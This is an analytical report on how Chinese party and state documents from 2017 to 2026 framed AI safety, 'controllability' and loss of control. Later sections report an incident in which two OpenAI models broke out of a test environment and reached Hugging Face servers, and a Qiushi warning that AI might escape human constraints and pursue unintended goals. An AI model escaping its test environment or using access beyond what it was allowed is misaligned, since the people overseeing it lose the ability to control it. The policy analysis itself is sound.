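In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage. It found that AI was harder to test than conventional networks and data, and that existing management methods did not suit it well. Li, Qi and Fang write in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* that a risk assessment framework for generative AI is urgently needed. They propose only preliminary indicators, which they tried out on the case of an AI assistant for doctors.

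China has thus made more progress on the "control" part of the target than on the "assessment" part. Officials can withhold a filing number from a chatbot, but they would learn little from their published tests about its model's most dangerous capabilities.

### The missing AI law

China still had no general AI law in November 2026, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. Without one, ministries acting on their own authority can punish companies only with warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and any heavier penalty has to come from another law.

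A group of scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published one possible model in August 2023. Article 15 of their unofficial draft, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), says the state is to implement the 2017 plan. The draft would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky products. A company would need a permit before it began research on a listed product, but only a filing for other products. Permit applicants would have to show that they had emergency procedures and staff qualified in human supervision. Such a law could cover a laboratory's unreleased model, which the present rules for public services do not.

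Others think the existing rules already cover most of what is needed. Xie, Ren and Zhou consider the regulatory system basically complete. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), at the state-run China Internet Network Information Center, write in *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* that the 2023 measures, the standards and the safety framework have laid a solid institutional foundation. A good argument for this approach is that regulators can issue specific rules quickly. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules for synthetic media and generative AI followed in 2023, and regulators issued rules for human-like companions in 2026. A general law drafted in 2021 might have focused mostly on video feeds. But fast rule-making helps only where an agency has the authority and the will to act, and so far the agencies have concentrated on services for the public.

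The government now appears to want a general law as well as sectoral rules. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. By the summer Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, was talking about speeding up the legislative process itself, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Zhejiang University scholars released their own draft law in October.

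At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, said the agency would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's report of the briefing gives no date for a draft. The agency also wants further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical rules for a system's whole life cycle. According to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang promised companies transition periods and "sandboxes", where they can test products under lighter rules. In return, developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Regular disclosures would give officials much of the information they need for the early-warning mechanism that the State Council ordered in 2017.

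## How party and security documents used the wording from 2018 to 2026

The leaders of the Communist Party, which directs China's government, adopted the plan's three-part formula a little over fifteen months after the plan's release. They were still using it in October 2026, but by then it no longer included the word "development", and party writers had begun to discuss AI escaping human control.

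### Xi's sentence of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI. An outside expert lectures at such sessions, Xi Jinping speaks, and state media publish a summary. DigiChina's introduction to its translation of the 2018 summary quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that the sessions also send signals to lower officials and polish the leaders' image.

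Xi spent most of his speech on growth and technology. Towards the end, he told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks from AI development, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控).

Xi almost certainly took the formula from the 2017 plan, although he does not name it in the published summary. He used the plan's label, "new generation" AI, throughout. The lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on the plan's advisory committee. Xi also wanted China to lead in AI theory and hold the high ground in core technologies. The State Council had demanded both in Part II of the plan, alongside secure and controllable applications.

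Some readers took "control" to mean mastery of the technology rather than control of its risks. South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reported that Xi wanted China to develop, control and use AI, and stressed his call for a firm grasp of core technologies. Xi did want China to hold those technologies, but he said so in a separate passage well before the sentence about risk.

### From controllable development to controllable AI

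In 2017 the State Council had asked for AI's "safe, reliable and controllable development" (安全、可靠、可控发展). Xi dropped "development" (发展) from this phrase and used it near the beginning of his sentence, as the source of the potential risks. Officials now had to ensure that AI itself, rather than its development, was controllable.

Applying "controllable" to AI itself, rather than to its development, makes it easier to read the word as a technical requirement. A government can keep a technology's development under control by steering investment, passing laws and retraining workers, even if nobody can switch off a particular machine. If AI itself has to be controllable, an official can reasonably ask whether a given car or chatbot will stop when told to.

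The shorter version is easier to read as a requirement for machines than the longer one was, but it doesn't prove that Xi meant it that way. "AI" in Chinese, as in English, can mean a whole field as well as a single system. His sentence came straight after remarks on smart cities and public security, and just before a call for research on law and ethics, so he may still have been thinking about effects on society. Officials also often shorten slogans, and he didn't explain the change.

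### The security bodies take up AI

The Central National Security Commission, which coordinates the party's security policy, discussed AI at a meeting on 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* presented the meeting as a warning about the technology. The Chinese wording covered AI in one short phrase, along with networks and data, calling for better "security governance" of all three (网络数据人工智能安全治理). The Commission put this task after protecting political security.

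According to Xinhua, the Commission's members also wanted real-time monitoring and timely warning of national security risks in general. The State Council had ordered a similar mechanism for AI in 2017. The Commission therefore shared the plan's concern but did not use the three-part formula.

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee came closer to the wording of Part V of the plan. In a decision on reform adopted at its Third Plenum, it ordered the creation of an AI safety supervision system (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The State Council had used almost the same words seven years earlier in the heading of the plan's section on supervision. *Anquan jianguan* is a common term for safety supervision, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing. But the leaders evidently did not think the existing system was enough.

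The Central Committee placed this order in the decision's section on national security, in a paragraph that also covered public emergencies, biosecurity and cybersecurity. It addressed generative AI separately in the section on culture, asking for better ways to develop and manage the technology. Party leaders could thus treat AI as both a public hazard and a matter of online content.

The State Council Information Office published a white paper on national security in May 2025. One of its headings is "Keep political security in first place" (坚持把政治安全摆在首位). This ranking comes from Xi's doctrine of holistic national security, and officials who follow it will read *anquan* in AI policy as, above all, a matter of party rule.

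### The formula returns in 2025 and 2026

The Politburo held its next session on AI on 25 April 2025. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* notes that it was the first since 2018 and that Xi stressed superiority in AI but also mentioned its risks. According to Xinhua, he repeated the 2018 wording of the formula. Before it, he named two means of achieving it: better laws, policies and ethical standards, and a system for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系).

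Xi also wanted AI chips and basic software that were *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or under China's own control. He used this phrase for dependence on foreign suppliers and a different one for AI's risks, which is evidence against reading "controllable" in the three-part formula to mean "Chinese-made".

The State Council repeated the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response in its "AI Plus" opinions that August. It asked for applications that were compliant, transparent and trustworthy (合规、透明、可信赖), and named opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination among the risks. This wording is more specific than the three-part formula.

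In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted the proposals on which the outline of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, was based. The Committee called for stronger AI governance in the proposals and repeated Xi's April list of laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards. It also listed AI, biology, outer space and the deep sea among the new fields in which China should build up its national security capacity.

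On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council published joint opinions on "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The tenth of their nineteen points, on AI Plus, mostly concerns smart cars, phones, humanoid robots, computing power and uses of AI in industry. Its last sentence repeats the monitoring system and the formula from Xi's April 2025 speech almost word for word, but leaves out his call for laws and ethical standards. A later point includes a brief instruction to strengthen governance of AI and biology.

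The two bodies set no deadline for the monitoring system and assigned no agency to build it. They put the party's financial and economic office and the National Development and Reform Commission, both economic bodies, in charge of coordinating work on the opinions as a whole.

| Date | Document or meeting | Wording | Link to the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session | 安全、可靠、可控 (secure, reliable, controllable) | Repeats the formula without "development" |
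| May 2023 | Central National Security Commission | 网络数据人工智能安全治理 (security governance of networks, data and AI) | Shares its concern |
| July 2024 | Central Committee decision | 人工智能安全监管制度 (AI safety supervision system) | Close to a heading in Part V |
| April 2025 | Politburo session | 安全、可靠、可控 | Repeats Xi's 2018 version |
| May 2025 | National security white paper | 政治安全 (political security) in first place | Shares its concern with national security |
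| August 2025 | State Council's AI Plus opinions | 安全可控 (secure and controllable); monitoring system | Repeats the short phrase and shares the concern |
| October 2025 | Central Committee proposals for the Five-Year Plan | 加强人工智能治理 (strengthen AI governance) | Shares its concern |
| October 2026 | Central Committee and State Council opinions | 安全、可靠、可控 | Repeats Xi's April 2025 sentence |

The three-part formula goes back to the plan, but officials have been learning it from Xi. None of the three party texts with the full formula names the plan, though this is weak evidence, because the party leadership outranks the State Council and has little reason to cite one of its plans as an authority. The later use of Xi's own words is stronger evidence. In June 2026 People's Daily opened an essay on AI and national security with Xi's sentence from 2018, and the October 2026 opinions copy his 2025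 speech.

The origin of the monitoring system is less certain. Part V of the plan had already ordered monitoring and early warning, as well as ways of handling emergencies. But the security bureaucracy uses these terms for all sorts of dangers, as the Commission did in 2023, so officials could have written the same sentence about AI without consulting the plan.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

In 2017, the State Council ordered research on AI and national security. The fullest public response from a security body is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. According to Caixin, which reported the article on 13 September 2026, Chen based it on Xi's instructions, the doctrine of holistic national security and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan.

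His six risks, as the Chinese financial site JRJ summarised them, range from rumours to warfare.

| Chen's risk | His examples | Nearest passage in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours | Social stability, in Part I |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws | Cybersecurity, in Part V |
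| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies using AI to gather data; Chinese users giving sensitive material to foreign AI products | Protection of secrets, in Part V |
| Technological monopoly | Export controls, entity lists and closed systems | Fear of falling behind, in Part I |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, unclear responsibility | Law, ethics and privacy, in Part I |
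| Warfare | AI for intelligence, targeting and command in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | AI as a means of strengthening defence |

Most of Chen's list fits the plan quite well, including secrets, privacy, social order and the fear of falling behind. He gave much more detail than the plan, partly because he could cite real products and a recent war. By his count, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.

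Chen's priorities were different, however. The State Council's 2017 list of risks began with employment, followed by law, ethics and privacy. The list also included economic security and social stability, but not political security. Chen began with the political system and ideology, and did not include jobs among his six risks. He also treated military AI as a danger, whereas the State Council had mostly presented it as something China needed.

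The six risks do not include people losing control of an AI system. Chen came closest to this in a remark about open-source agents, which were popular in China earlier in the year under the nickname "lobster". He worried that someone could misuse them to take over a user's device remotely or obtain private data.

According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen proposed a platform for supervising AI security, with monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. He also wanted more work on chips and software. The proposed platform is close to what the State Council had ordered in Part V, so the minister evidently thought that work was unfinished.

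### Loss of control enters the language

In 2021 the ethics committee under the plan's office wrote that AI must always remain "under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). In October 2023 the Chinese government used the same words for an international audience in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which made the people and organisations developing AI responsible for keeping AI under human control.

The government also listed four qualities to improve in AI technology, which Xinhua quotes as safety, reliability, controllability and fairness (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). The grammar here clearly makes controllability a property of the technology, which it was not in the plan.

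Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling for timely improvements in measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) and for AI to stay under human control. In its commentary on the speech, Xinhua used the old formula to explain Xi's phrase "trusted tool", saying that a trustworthy AI is safe, reliable and controllable. It added that this was not meant to shackle AI's development.

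A week later the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan about two OpenAI models. That month the models had broken out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong compared them to exam candidates who climb out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, but also reported the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

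The strongest warning came on 16 November, in a Qiushi essay signed Qing Yuan. The writer saw signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. The writer also warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), a runaway growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. This warning is one sentence in a long essay on global governance, but the writer presented it as more alarming than the deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons listed earlier in the same paragraph.

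On 27 November Qiushi's website published the essay's proposals as a separate piece. This version kept the calls for human control, safety "red lines" and room for companies to experiment, but left out the sentence about human survival.

Xi also raised the subject with the American president, Donald Trump. At the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua, he said that humans must keep *guankong* over AI technology (人类对人工智能技术的管控). The State Council had used the same word in its target for 2025, apparently meaning control by the government. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi returned to the wording of 2021 and 2023. Xinhua reported that he wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times.

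Xinhua attributed that sentence to Xi and did not list it among the points both sides agreed on. It reported that Trump proposed cooperation on "superintelligence" along with farm products and energy. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), contrasted the two leaders' positions. China's account is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted to say about AI, but not of a joint commitment.

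"Human control" is also as vague as "controllable" about who is in charge, an engineer with a stop button or the state.

### What the repetition shows

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the Qiushi essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). On this view, Chinese leaders and party writers are growing more worried about advanced AI, and they now mean the older wording about control more literally.

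Others stress the regime and its ambitions. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, pointed to Chen's fear for the political system and Beijing's refusal to slow down. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, which includes a translation of Chen's article, observed that China planned to advance on all AI fronts despite its concerns. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, found that regime security and a preference for preventing threats early remained central to Xi's security policy. She was writing about security in general, but Chen's article fits her account closely.

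The three-part formula itself gives little support to Sheehan's view. Xi used the same words in 2018, when language models could barely write a coherent page, and in 2025, when they could write software. In October 2026 the party put the formula at the end of a paragraph about selling more AI. Because the wording stayed the same while the technology and the context changed, it is probably a stock phrase, at least for most of the officials who copy it.

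The newer language is harder to explain that way. A warning that AI might develop its own goals and threaten humanity adds nothing to the case for censoring rumours, and Chen made that case without it. Qiushi could also cite recent incidents. Some people near the top of the party probably now take loss of control seriously, though one sentence in a journal does not show how many, or whether they influence the security ministry.

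Such warnings also have a diplomatic use. Zhong blamed the OpenAI incident on American policy, which in his view left too much to the market and put too little emphasis on safety. Like Xi, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. He wanted leading AI companies to proceed cautiously and add guardrails to their models, but said the answer to the risk was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI.
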